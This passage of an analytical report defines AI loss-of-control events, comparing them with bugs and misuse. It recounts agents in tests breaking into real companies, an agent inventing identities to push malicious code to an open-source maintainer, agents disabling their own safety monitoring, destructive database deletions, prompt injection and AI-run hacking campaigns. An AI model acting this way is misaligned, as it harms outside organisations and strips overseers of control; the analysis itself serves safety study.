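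The models were tested without filters, a form the public cannot use, so the tests may not show how common such events will be. Anthropic likewise says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did in Irregular's tests. But such filters only stop a model from carrying out an attack, and switching them off doesn't instruct it to invent people and deceive a volunteer.

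### Events in ordinary use

AISI saw "no clear indication of similar activity outside of testing scenarios". Milder events do occur in ordinary use, such as the deletion of Lemkin's database, but the public evidence for them is often weaker than the evidence from tests, where investigators can read a transcript of every step.

Meta's Muse, a personal assistant downloaded more than 10 million times after its launch in September 2026, is an example. Reuters reviewed over two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees complained of things Muse had done unasked, and The Straits Times carried the report as *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. Muse reminded one employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app she had not knowingly given it access to. A colleague found that Muse had permission to read notifications on Android phones by default. Muse also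 sent another employee two bank balances, though the employee had not asked about banking.

The reminder is plausibly a small loss of control event from the user's side, since Muse read something she had not meant it to use, but it may not be one from Meta's side, because the company had set the default. How to classify the bank balances depends on whether they belonged to another customer, which we can't tell from the message alone. If they did, Muse disclosed private data. Meta says that many such messages were hallucinations, meaning that the model made them up. If this was one of them, Muse sent a false and alarming message but disclosed nothing.

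### Did the models do what they were asked?

Anthropic argues that its three incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software and setup around the model). It saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. The models had been told to attack something and believed, "arguably reasonably", that whatever they found was part of the exercise. Google also denies that its cases were misalignment, arguing that Gemini stopped when it realised what it was doing.

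This defence is stronger the more the instructions led the agent to the real target. Suppose the dispatcher at the delivery firm gives her agent a practice copy of the order system, says that none of the orders are real and tells it to cancel them all. But an engineer has connected the copy to the live system by mistake, so 200 customers lose their orders. It would be odd to say that the dispatcher lost control of the agent, because it did what she asked on the system she gave it.

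Now suppose she tells the agent to cancel the orders of an invented customer, Northgate Kitchens, in the practice system. The agent can't open the practice system, so it searches the web, finds a real firm with that name and cancels orders on the firm's website. She has again told it that nothing is real, but this time the agent has also picked a target she never gave it.

Irregular's tests were closer to this second version. The firm says it had given the models the internal addresses of the simulated target, and that models went after the real domain "despite receiving no such instructions". Anthropic stresses that nobody had forbidden the models to look elsewhere. Both statements can be true. Together they describe an implied limit, which the models crossed believing that it made no difference.

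The defence also gets weaker as a run goes on. It applies to a model that has seen nothing to contradict its instructions, but less well to Mythos 5, which had spotted the danger and dismissed it on poor grounds. Opus 4.7 had recognised that it was inside a real company's systems, but this did not make it stop in any of its four runs. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

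The model's beliefs hardly matter to the affected organisation, because its data has gone either way. A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) takes this view and says that "misconfigurations" are "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". It calls for federal standards for testing and containment, and for a duty to disclose.

An event should count when an agent has a significant effect on something real outside the scope of its task. Real effects alone are not enough, because the 200 cancelled orders would then count too, and the term would no longer distinguish a system that left its task from one that somebody had connected to the wrong database. The break-ins by Claude and Gemini meet this standard, and so does OpenAI's. Meta's very probably does, since Irregular told CNN that it was "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". What a model had been told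 affects how much the event reveals about the model, not whether the event counts. The event involving Opus 4.7 revealed a good deal about it, while the one involving the research model revealed rather less.

The defence is weaker in AISI's case. OpenAI says that the prompt specified which networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. AISI had given the agents internet access and had not told them they lacked it. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls the conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher would never have chosen. The comparison fits because the agent was still trying to solve the challenge.

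AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, says it is "uncertain to what extent the model recognised" that its targets were real people. An agent that edits its record after being challenged acts as though a real person might read it, but it might do the same in a game.

### What "stopped in time" can mean

AISI contained the activity within an hour of detecting it, but the activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July, and during that time the outcome depended on strangers. If the maintainer had been tired or careless, the code might have reached the project's users before AISI knew about it. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

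In the US agencies' terms, the attack on the open-source project was a near-miss for its users, because the malicious code put them at risk but never reached them. It was already an incident for AISI, because its agent had created false identities and used them on a real person.

Gemini's case involves a similar confusion. Google told the *Wall Street Journal* that the break-ins did not warrant public disclosure because they had caused the companies no harm, Engadget reports. But the model had already entered three companies' systems when it decided to stop, so these were not near-misses, although stopping limited the damage and is to Google's credit. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, treats Meta's break-in as an incident even though it records no damage. An AI system wrote the entry's explanation, so it carries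 little authority, but the reasoning is sound.

A true near-miss would be an agent finding that it had internet access and not using it, or OpenAI's model writing the email scripts but never running them.

### What aviation does with near-misses

Aviation authorities collect reports of near-misses because crashes are too rare and too destructive to be the main way of learning what is unsafe. The same mistake usually happens several times without harm before it kills anyone. In December 1974, the pilots of TWA Flight 514, approaching Dulles airport near Washington, misunderstood when they could descend and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not get the warning.

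The United States set up a confidential reporting system for aviation in 1976. NASA runs it so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the regulator that can suspend their licences. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

A single fault in Irregular's tests affected four companies, which, like the airlines in 1974, had no shared place to report it. Anthropic's earliest incidents were in April and Google's were in May, but a shared system would not have helped then because nobody had noticed them. A flight crew usually knows when it has narrowly missed a mountain, whereas a developer's only evidence that an agent has reached the real internet may be a log that no one has read.

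Such events are hard to find in the logs. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The logs also contain many attacks that the testers asked for, which ordinary security tools flag too. Near-miss reporting for AI agents would therefore have to start with a requirement to search the logs. Anthropic did such a search in July, and AISI is now auditing its past tests for similar behaviour.

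Protection from blame would partly carry over. An engineer who discovers that she left a test connected to the internet should be able to say so without losing her job, and Anthropic says it follows a "blameless postmortem culture". Companies have a weaker claim to this protection, because they have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the people harmed are often outsiders who need to be told so that they can, for example, change their passwords. Anthropic tried to contact the organisations that Claude had broken into, and the two it reached had not detected the intrusion.

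## How does loss of control differ from a bug or an outage?

A bug is a defect in a program's code or configuration that makes it behave wrongly, and an outage is a period when a service is unavailable, whatever the cause. Either can do more damage than most loss of control events. In 2012 a trading program that malfunctioned for 45 minutes cost the American brokerage Knight Capital over $460 million, whereas the false murder tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted in July 2026 did no known damage. Knight's program also acted too fast for its staff to keep up, so neither the amount of harm nor the speed separates loss of control from ordinary failure.

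### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr, 2004) sets out the standard vocabulary engineers use for computer systems that go wrong. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is whatever investigators judge to have caused the error.

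A bug is one kind of fault, and an outage is one kind of failure. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input or condition activates it and produces an error. The error may spread through the system, and if it reaches the service that users receive, the system fails. If that system is part of a larger one, its failure becomes a fault in the larger system, and the process starts again.

Knight's loss on 1 August 2012 involved every step in this chain. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described it in an October 2013 order against the firm. Knight's SMARS program filled customers' orders by sending smaller orders to stock exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to detect when a customer's order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program without testing whether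 Power Peg still worked.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran SMARS. A technician did not copy it to the eighth, and nobody reviewed the work. The new code reused a flag, a marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. This left a dormant fault on the eighth server, where the flag would still start Power Peg.

When the market opened, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and activated the fault. The error was in the server's internal state, since Power Peg had no working count of the shares already bought or sold and so treated filled orders as unfilled. The failure was the millions of orders that SMARS sent to the exchanges while handling 212 small customer orders. These produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80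 of the stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in the other 74.

Before trading began, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. After trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Orders on those servers then started Power Peg too.

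The same chain partly fits the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database. The loss of his data was a failure, and Replit's practice of leaving live data open to the coding agent was a fault. But the model also had to generate the command, and nobody can identify the fault behind that as the SEC could identify the eighth server. An engineer could call the model's parameters faulty, but the same parameters also produced all of the agent's useful work.

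### Five proposed differences

Five features might distinguish a loss of control event from an ordinary software failure:

- the agent selects its actions towards a goal;
- it finds another route when one is blocked;
- investigators cannot trace the cause to a line of code;
- rerunning the system may not reproduce the event;
- a patch, meaning a change that corrects a flaw, closes one route but leaves the tendency.

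Knight's program and the Morris worm are useful tests of each because both were ordinary programs that escaped their owners' control. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the worm on 2 November 1988 and meant it to spread without drawing attention. He had it check whether a machine already held a copy, but he feared that administrators would fake the answer, so he made it install itself anyway one time in seven. This rate was far too high, and the copies piled up until machines stopped working. By the usual estimate, the worm reached about 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet. Morris and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but according to the appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, the clogged network delayed the message until it was too late.

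A better test for loss of control than goal-directed selection is whether the system arrived at an action outside its task scope that nobody wrote into it or asked for. Goal-directed selection, taken loosely, also covers a chess program choosing its moves and the Morris worm, which picked new targets from the addresses it found. SMARS sent far too many orders, but only of the kinds that Knight's programmers had once written it to send. Morris likewise wrote the worm's methods of entry, whereas nobody at OpenAI wrote or requested the break-in at Hugging Face.

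Software could work around obstacles before AI agents existed. Morris gave his worm several ways into a machine, and when one failed, it tried the next. Internet routers send traffic around broken links. Agents can also come up with a route that nobody listed, as Claude Mythos Preview did when a university's tool returned an error. But an agent can cause a loss of control event without working around anything, as happened when an agent emptied Lemkin's database with nothing blocking it.

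Investigators traced both older cases to particular pieces of code. They often cannot do this with agents, or with neural networks in general, so the absence of a faulty line of code does not by itself indicate loss of control. For example, a spam filter may file a wedding invitation as junk without having a faulty line, and nobody would say its owner had lost control of it.

Reproducibility is the weakest of the five. Knight could presumably have sent the same orders to the same server and got the same result. The worm made some choices at random, so no two outbreaks would have matched machine for machine. Avizienis and colleagues distinguish "solid" faults, which engineers can activate at will, from "elusive" faults, which they can't, and programmers have struggled with elusive faults for decades. An agent's breach of a limit would also still be a breach if it happened on every run.

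The difference is clearer after a patch. Deleting Power Peg would have ended that danger for good, and administrators who closed the holes the worm used were safe from that worm. OpenAI's repairs to its package store, by contrast, kept agents off the internet for less than two days. But organisations, like agents, can have tendencies that outlast a patch, and a firm that installs code without a second check will probably do so again. OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that better instructions can change an agent's tendencies. This difference can't be used to classify an event until someone has applied a patch. It matters more afterwards, when a developer has to decide whether the repair is finished.

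Only the narrower form of goal-directed selection reliably distinguishes loss of control from a bug or an outage. The other features are common in loss of control events, but ordinary software can have most of them, and an event can count as loss of control without them.

### Two questions and four kinds of event

An investigator can ask whether the system itself chose an action outside its scope and whether people stopped it before the main harm was done. The two answers are independent.

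| | People stopped it in time | People did not stop it in time |
|---|---|---|
| The system chose an out-of-scope action | The invented agent that deleted closed accounts; OpenAI's model that wrote scripts to copy outgoing email; AISI's agent that tried to get malicious code into an open-source project | The deletion of Lemkin's database; the break-in at Hugging Face; the break-ins by Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 |
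| The system did not choose one | The invented bug that deleted the same accounts; faulty updates that engineers withdraw after a small trial | Knight Capital; the Morris worm; Microsoft's outage of November 2026 |

Both cells in the upper row contain loss of control events under the US agencies' definition. Stricter definitions, such as IST's, would include only some of the cases in the upper right. The lower right contains some of the most expensive failures in the table, so the fact that nobody could stop a failure is poor evidence that an AI system was out of control.

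Some placements are debatable. AISI's agent is on the left because a maintainer refused its code, but he didn't work for AISI, and the institute had not yet noticed the attack. Lemkin got his data back, but that was a repair made after the deletion. The worm is in the lower row because Morris, who ran it, wrote the break-ins himself, though it was plainly out of scope for the people who owned the machines it entered.

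Google's Gemini doesn't fit either column well, because nobody stopped it but, by Google's account, it stopped itself before doing much harm.

### Is it only a bad specification?

An engineer could accept all of this and still deny that this is a new kind of failure. On this view, OpenAI's agents pursued the scores that OpenAI had specified, and the mistake was in the specification. Avizienis and colleagues already cover this case, since they say a system can fail either because it doesn't comply with its specification or because the specification doesn't adequately describe what the system is for.

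Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, strengthens this objection. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), she argues that accidents can happen when no component has failed. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. Investigators concluded that the lander's legs probably produced a brief signal as they unfolded, and that the software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines. Such signals were normal for legs of that type. The software met its written requirements, but they didn't mention the signal.

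Leveson's STAMP model treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller has to keep the process within limits called safety constraints, and it relies on a "process model", its picture of what the process is doing. An accident may follow if the constraints are inadequate, the feedback arrives late or the picture is wrong, even if every part works as designed.

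Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply this model to AI. For each part of the control loop, they write prompts that help a safety team find ways an AI system could upset the loop. They argue that traditional methods of finding hazards work best when components break and when programmers have explicitly written a system's objectives. But AI systems may learn and develop new abilities, and each AI system may be "operating exactly as it was trained" while the whole system enters a dangerous state.

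The model fits both old and new cases. Knight's 97 emails were feedback that nobody acted on. Mythos 5 had a wrong process model when it concluded that the real internet was part of a simulation. OpenAI's constraints on the package store were inadequate, and its feedback about the attack on Hugging Face came too late. If one model explains all three cases, a critic may fairly ask why AI needs a separate category.

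However, STAMP covers all three because it uses "loss of control" broadly. Barrett and colleagues say that a controlled system leaves its safety constraints because control has been lost. Knight's trading was therefore a loss of control in Leveson's sense, as were most serious accidents in factories and aircraft. A safety team can learn a great deal from this model, but not which accidents began with an uninstructed action. The work on AI is also at an early stage. Barrett and colleagues concentrate on a simple system with one controller, do not try to address alignment and have not fully dealt with groups of agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

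The lander case also differs from Lemkin's because the lander's software followed an incomplete requirement, whereas Replit's agent disobeyed a complete instruction to change nothing. OpenAI had likewise told its agents to use only the named flaw. The objector can reply that the specification that mattered was set in training, when the developer rewarded finished tasks, and that a later instruction was never going to outweigh it. That is plausible for OpenAI's agents but much less certain for Replit's.

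Bugs and loss of control need different repairs, even if both result from a flawed specification. If a lander's software lacks a requirement to ignore a certain signal, engineers can find the omission, add the requirement and test that the new program meets it. Nobody can read the specification that a model has in effect absorbed from its training. A developer who corrects the scoring used in training has to train the model again, run it in many situations and estimate whether the unwanted behaviour has become rarer.

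During an event, people trying to contain an agent also have to allow for the possibility that it will look for another way to proceed when they block one. Knight's program did not adapt to what the staff did, even though their actions made matters worse. Specification failures may well explain how many of these events start, but that explanation gives responders little help in stopping one.

### The outages of 12 to 17 November 2026

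Many people blamed AI for a run of outages in November 2026. Microsoft's email service failed on 12 November. Over the following days, systems failed at JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, the software company Workday, the NSA, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, according to Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*. Every affected organisation said the root problem was not a hack.

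Microsoft gave the fullest explanation. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that Charles Lamanna, the executive in charge of the affected products, blamed a combination of three factors. In July, the company began installing a defective fix on its gateway servers, which direct customers' traffic. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months without causing trouble. Microsoft's tests missed the defect because they used different traffic and weaker machines, and the defect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores.

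About 15 hours before the outage, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's messaging service, automatically moved to the gateway that also served email. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was out of service because of an unrelated problem the day before. The added load activated the defect, and servers stopped responding. The system sent their traffic to the remaining servers, which then failed as well. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers in North America were unresponsive, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Each server's failure acted as a fault for the rest, as in the chain that Avizienis and colleagues describe.

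The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November until 16:10 the next day, as IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports. Restored servers failed again under the backlog of traffic, and the usual tools could not quickly reverse a change made months earlier. Engineers also struggled to coordinate and to understand the problem clearly, exchanging more than 11,000 messages across 11 chats, according to internal memos obtained by Reuters and described in Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage*.

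The FAA's failure began on 13 November at about 3:30 pm Eastern time. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the agency's telecommunications network was receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which destabilised older equipment and disrupted radar and radio at 17 of the 22 centres that control long-distance flights. Controllers halted nearly all departures for about five hours. They acted in time to keep most aircraft out of the disrupted airspace and so limit the risk of collisions, but people did not act in time to prevent missed flights. The failure affected 1.5 million passengers over three days, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*.

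The FAA and L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, still disagree about the cause. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes the preliminary findings that the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress on 1 December. According to Bedford, an L3Harris technician installing a device in El Dorado, Arkansas, did not know that the fibre-optic line he was connecting was faulty. The technician "ultimately forced it through", Bedford said, and a flood of signals spread from a backup copper line. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre.

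Hewlett Packard Enterprise said the device it sold had worked as configured. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, told senators on 2 December that L3Harris had misconfigured the router and that the network had not been monitored enough. He also admitted that the FAA should have supervised the contractor better, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). His department has asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris.

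JPMorgan Chase gave a much less detailed explanation. On 16 November the bank reported a "software bug in on-premise hardware systems" and no evidence of an attack, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions*. *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that an FBI official traced the problem to software Chase had released earlier that day. United, which briefly delayed departures the same day, cited only a technology problem.

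### Mullin's theory

On the evening of 16 November, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that AI might be responsible. Lichtenberg quotes him as saying "I believe that it's the SI". The longer quotation in Vasile (2026), in *Mullin*, shows that he was repeating the words of a technology industry contact he would not name. The contact's theory was that AI systems that write code and repair themselves work too fast for older systems to keep up. Mullin said this "kind of makes sense to me". In the same interview he said he was 98% confident that there was no cyberattack, and called the incidents "all individually unrelated".

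The theory gets some support from the way companies now work, because they are making more software changes and each change could break something. Experts interviewed by Walker (2026) in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* say that AI models find security flaws so quickly that organisations are rushing to correct them, and that AI tools produce new code faster than people can review it. Microsoft corrected about 1,400 security flaws in its October update, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Entrepreneur.

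Gary Marcus, an AI critic and emeritus professor at New York University, told Lichtenberg that he shared the contact's intuition and doubted the companies were being fully candid. His doubt is reasonable, particularly about Chase, which has published almost nothing. But his agreement with an anonymous source's intuition adds little evidence, and he acknowledged that somebody would still have to do the forensic work.

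The detailed accounts give causes other than AI. At the FAA, a fast flood of traffic from network hardware overwhelmed old equipment during an installation, which may be why the AI theory sounded plausible. The FAA, L3Harris and Hewlett Packard Enterprise all had reasons to blame somebody else, but none of them blamed AI. Microsoft's defect dated from July, and the extra load came from a routine transfer of Teams traffic. No evidence connects either event to the other or to Chase's software release.

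Even the idea that hurried patches caused the outages fits some of them better than others. Chase may have rushed its same-day release, although the bank hasn't said so. Microsoft introduced its change over several weeks, well before October's large batch of fixes, and the FAA's contractor was replacing an old copper line that was due to be discontinued.

The week may also have been less unusual than it seemed. Downdetector, a website that collects users' reports of outages, received nearly 6 million from the US in the seven days to 16 November, its highest weekly total in a year. But Walker reports that the previous 30 days had included only three major outages, compared with the usual five. Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb told Walker that cascading failures had been happening for decades and that these had nothing to do with AI writing code. She may be right, but outsiders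 don't have enough information to be that certain, at least about Chase.

### AI-written code and hurried patches

Whether AI wrote Microsoft's defective fix is a separate question from whether an AI agent attacked or altered its servers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2025 that AI was writing as much as 30% of the company's code, according to Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt*. El Cronista reports that Microsoft's final review ruled out AI tools as a cause. According to other accounts, the company ruled out only a cyberattack and AI agents, which would leave AI-written code as a possible cause.

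Suppose an AI agent did write the fix at an engineer's request, and people tested and installed the code without noticing a hidden defect. The agent did the task badly but stayed within its scope. By November it was no longer involved, because the servers were running finished code that would have behaved the same way whoever wrote it. The outage would have been an ordinary failure caused by an AI-written bug. That would change if the agent had inserted the defect against its instructions or hidden a failed test from the engineer.

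Hurried patches are even further from loss of control, because managers who respond to AI-discovered flaws by shortening their tests have chosen the risk. The theory that Mullin relayed doesn't describe loss of control either. If companies tell AI systems to rewrite software quickly, and the new software overloads old equipment, AI has helped cause an outage while doing what its operators asked. The outage would be a loss of control event only if the systems had made significant changes that their operators had not allowed.

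AI-written code could still weaken people's control over time. Hindustan Times describes "comprehension debt", in which no engineer fully understands a system that has failed. This resembles the passive loss of control described by the House of Lords Library, in which people gradually stop overseeing their systems. Comprehension debt builds up over months or years and could make any outage longer, but an outage that is hard to repair is still not an action the AI took without instructions.

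A loss of control event can also happen without causing an outage. Microsoft plans to use AI agents to help engineers analyse data about the health of its systems, Business Today reports. Suppose such an agent is only allowed to read the data, but it finds a way to restart a group of failing servers and ends an outage ten minutes early. Customers would be pleased, and the code might have no bugs. But the agent would have taken control of live servers without permission, and Microsoft would need to find out how before the agent restarted the wrong ones.

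## How does loss of control differ from misuse?

Misuse is harm that a person directs an AI system to cause, whether that person is the operator, a user, or an outsider who hijacked the system. In a loss of control event, nobody directed the harmful action. The two can look the same to the victim. A company that finds an AI agent copying its database cannot tell from the break-in alone whether anybody ordered it.

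Here, a user is someone who makes requests of an agent that another person or organisation runs. Suppose the delivery firm lets customers send messages to its agent. The table shows how the agent could do harm under each kind of direction.

| Who directed the action | What happens at the delivery firm | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | The manager tells the agent to log in to a rival's system with a stolen password | Misuse |
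| A user | A customer gets the agent to reveal where his former wife now lives | Misuse |
| An outsider who hijacked the agent | A fraudster's delivery note makes the agent send a whole street's parcels to him | Misuse by the fraudster; the US agencies do not count it as a control incident |
| Nobody | The agent cancels another company's booking to free a van | Loss of control event |

The hijacked agent is the hardest case to classify as misuse or loss of control. The firm has lost control of it in the everyday sense, since the agent is now following a fraudster's instructions.

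### GTG-1002 and ARTEX

People can direct an AI system while doing little of the work themselves. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group that it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

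The group made the main decisions itself. Its members chose the targets and approved the move from studying a network to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials to get further in, and the final selection of data to take. In one example, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours going through a victim's database, and a person then spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to copy.

Anthropic believes this was the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". That may be a fair description of who did the work, but an AI can do most of the work in an attack that people direct, as they did here. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, set up the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, but none of them chose Hugging Face as a target.

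Anthropic had trained Claude to avoid harmful work of this kind, but the group misled the model about its purpose, so the company's safeguards failed at first. Claude was still doing what the people running it wanted. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues cyberattacks, likewise records a campaign in which human operators used AI agents. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have credentials that did not work. This was the closest it came to uninstructed behaviour. The group can't have wanted it, but it was poor work rather than a breach of a limit.

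ARTEX gives a similar arrangement to people with much less skill. A developer released it in July 2026 as an open-source program for testing network security. A person types an objective in plain language, and ARTEX turns it into commands that AI agents carry out, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*. It has no model of its own and connects to models from several companies.

On 13 November 2026, the FBI warned that attackers had been using the AI hacking tool ARTEX since at least August. Some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists several campaigns, including one against South Korean banks that exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. In another, a group aligned with China tried to enter the Microsoft 365 systems of more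 than 2,250 organisations, and the security firm Huntress found at least 162 compromised. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* makes clear that the larger number refers to attempted access, though some reports treat it as a count of breaches.

### Why hijacked agents count as instructed

In July 2025, an update to Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant, introduced a prompt telling the agent to delete files, shut down servers and remove data from the cloud. Amazon issued a patch two days later. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026) describes the case in summarizing a report by the Center for Internet Security. According to that report, training can make models better at handling planted instructions but doesn't provide enough protection by itself.

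An agent that followed an injected prompt could ruin its operator's business, but the destructive plan would be the attacker's. NIST, NSA and CISA say in a footnote that they consider actions resulting from prompt injection to be instructed. They treat the same way an "intentionally backdoored model", which someone has tampered with so that it behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger.

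The footnote doesn't give a reason for this rule. The lawyers writing in National Law Review see the underlying question as whether "the agent itself departed from its mandate". The rule also makes counts of control incidents easier to interpret. If the counts included hijackings, a rise could mean that agents had become less reliable or only that fraudsters had become more active.

The exclusion covers only the actions that the attacker directed. Suppose a fraudster's note tells a delivery agent to send a street's parcels to his address. The carrier's website rejects the change, so the agent finds another firm's password and uses it to make the change. The fraudster asked for the new address but never mentioned a password, so using one was arguably an uninstructed action. The firm running the agent would have to investigate both the hijacking and the agent's response to being refused. The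 agencies leave some room for such cases by saying only that hijacked actions are not the "primary cause" of a control incident.

### One event, two kinds of incident

The US agencies define a control incident by its source, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, a system or its information, so one event can be both. The Hugging Face breach was a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face. Both the breach and GTG-1002's attacks were intrusions, but people directed GTG-1002's attacks, while the research firm Forrester stresses that no human operator directed the models' activity in the breach.

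The line between loss of control and cybersecurity incidents is less clear than the agencies' example of an unauthorised payment suggests. The federal definition of a cybersecurity incident includes violations of "security policies, security procedures, or acceptable use policies", as well as threats to information and computer systems. If the delivery firm's acceptable use policy prohibits unapproved payments, an agent that makes one has arguably caused a cybersecurity incident too.

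### An approved goal and an unapproved route

An agent can pursue exactly the goal it was given in a way its operator never allowed. Eurasia Review describes a purchasing agent that is allowed to compare offers but not place an order, and a research agent that is allowed to inspect a project's code but not contact its maintainer. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a real case in which OpenAI's agents shared files through a public file-hosting website, although their task required them to use only local files.

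TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* objects to calling such agents "rogue" because they "are doing exactly what they are designed to do". OpenAI likewise said the agents in the Hugging Face breach were pursuing the challenges it had assigned, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI admits to 'wiki incident'*.

Both may be right about the goal, but the US definition depends on whether anybody directed the agent to take the action. A courier who drives across someone's garden to deliver a parcel on time is doing his assigned job, but his firm did not tell him to cross the garden. Similarly, OpenAI's agents were pursuing their assigned task, but nobody directed them to take the actions they took. Calling them "rogue" is misleading only if it suggests that they had abandoned that task.

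### An instruction that seems to permit anything

Suppose the dispatcher types, "Get these parcels out today, whatever it takes." She can hardly complain if the agent hires an outside carrier at double the usual price. But if it breaks into a rival's account and takes over the rival's vans, she can fairly say that nobody would read her message that way. She set no explicit limit, but the US definition also covers implicit limits.

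Operators may also give an agent a narrow task and very broad permissions. In May 2026, an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the company's entire live database and its backups. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports the chief executive's explanation that the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone. On this account, the company's own settings allowed the deletion and made it much easier, but no one instructed the agent to delete the data.

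Misuse can also involve a broad instruction. Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, describes an attacker who ran an agent through the messaging app Telegram. The agent, which used a DeepSeek model, found targets and began attacks without human intervention. The attacker also exploited systems by hand, and only this manual work had confirmed effects. He may not have known in advance whom the agent would attack, but he had given it the job of attacking strangers, so its choice of victim was within the scope of its task.

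Cases where an operator keeps an instruction vague on purpose are harder to classify. If the delivery firm's manager doesn't care whose vans the agent takes and has set no limit on how it gets them, the agent has no limit to breach. The harm is then closer to misuse, or at least recklessness, than to loss of control.

### Harmless text that an agent takes as an order

A customer writes in her delivery notes, "Please cancel everything else, this is the only one I need." She means her own other orders, but the firm's AI agent cancels every order the firm has that day. The customer is neither the operator nor an attacker, so nobody instructed the agent to do this.

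Suppose a fraudster writes the same sentence, hoping to shut the firm down for a day. The agent's log could be identical, but the US agencies would treat the cancellations as instructed. Classifying the event therefore depends on what the writer of the note meant, which can't be determined from the log. This is awkward, but it makes some sense because there is someone to catch in the fraudster's case.

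An agent can also misread its operator. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* describes an agent that took an instruction not to send messages about a task as a reason to turn off alerts to OpenAI's security team. A model can also write instructions itself. IT-Online reported that an OpenAI research model put unrelated instructions into its own summaries. These didn't come from an operator or an adversary, so no person asked for anything the model does because of them.

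The definition is less useful when a customer openly pesters the agent into paying a refund she isn't due. She hasn't planted or hacked anything, but she knows the firm would refuse. The agencies do not define "adversarial source", so two firms could reasonably classify her differently.

### Can anyone tell the difference in time?

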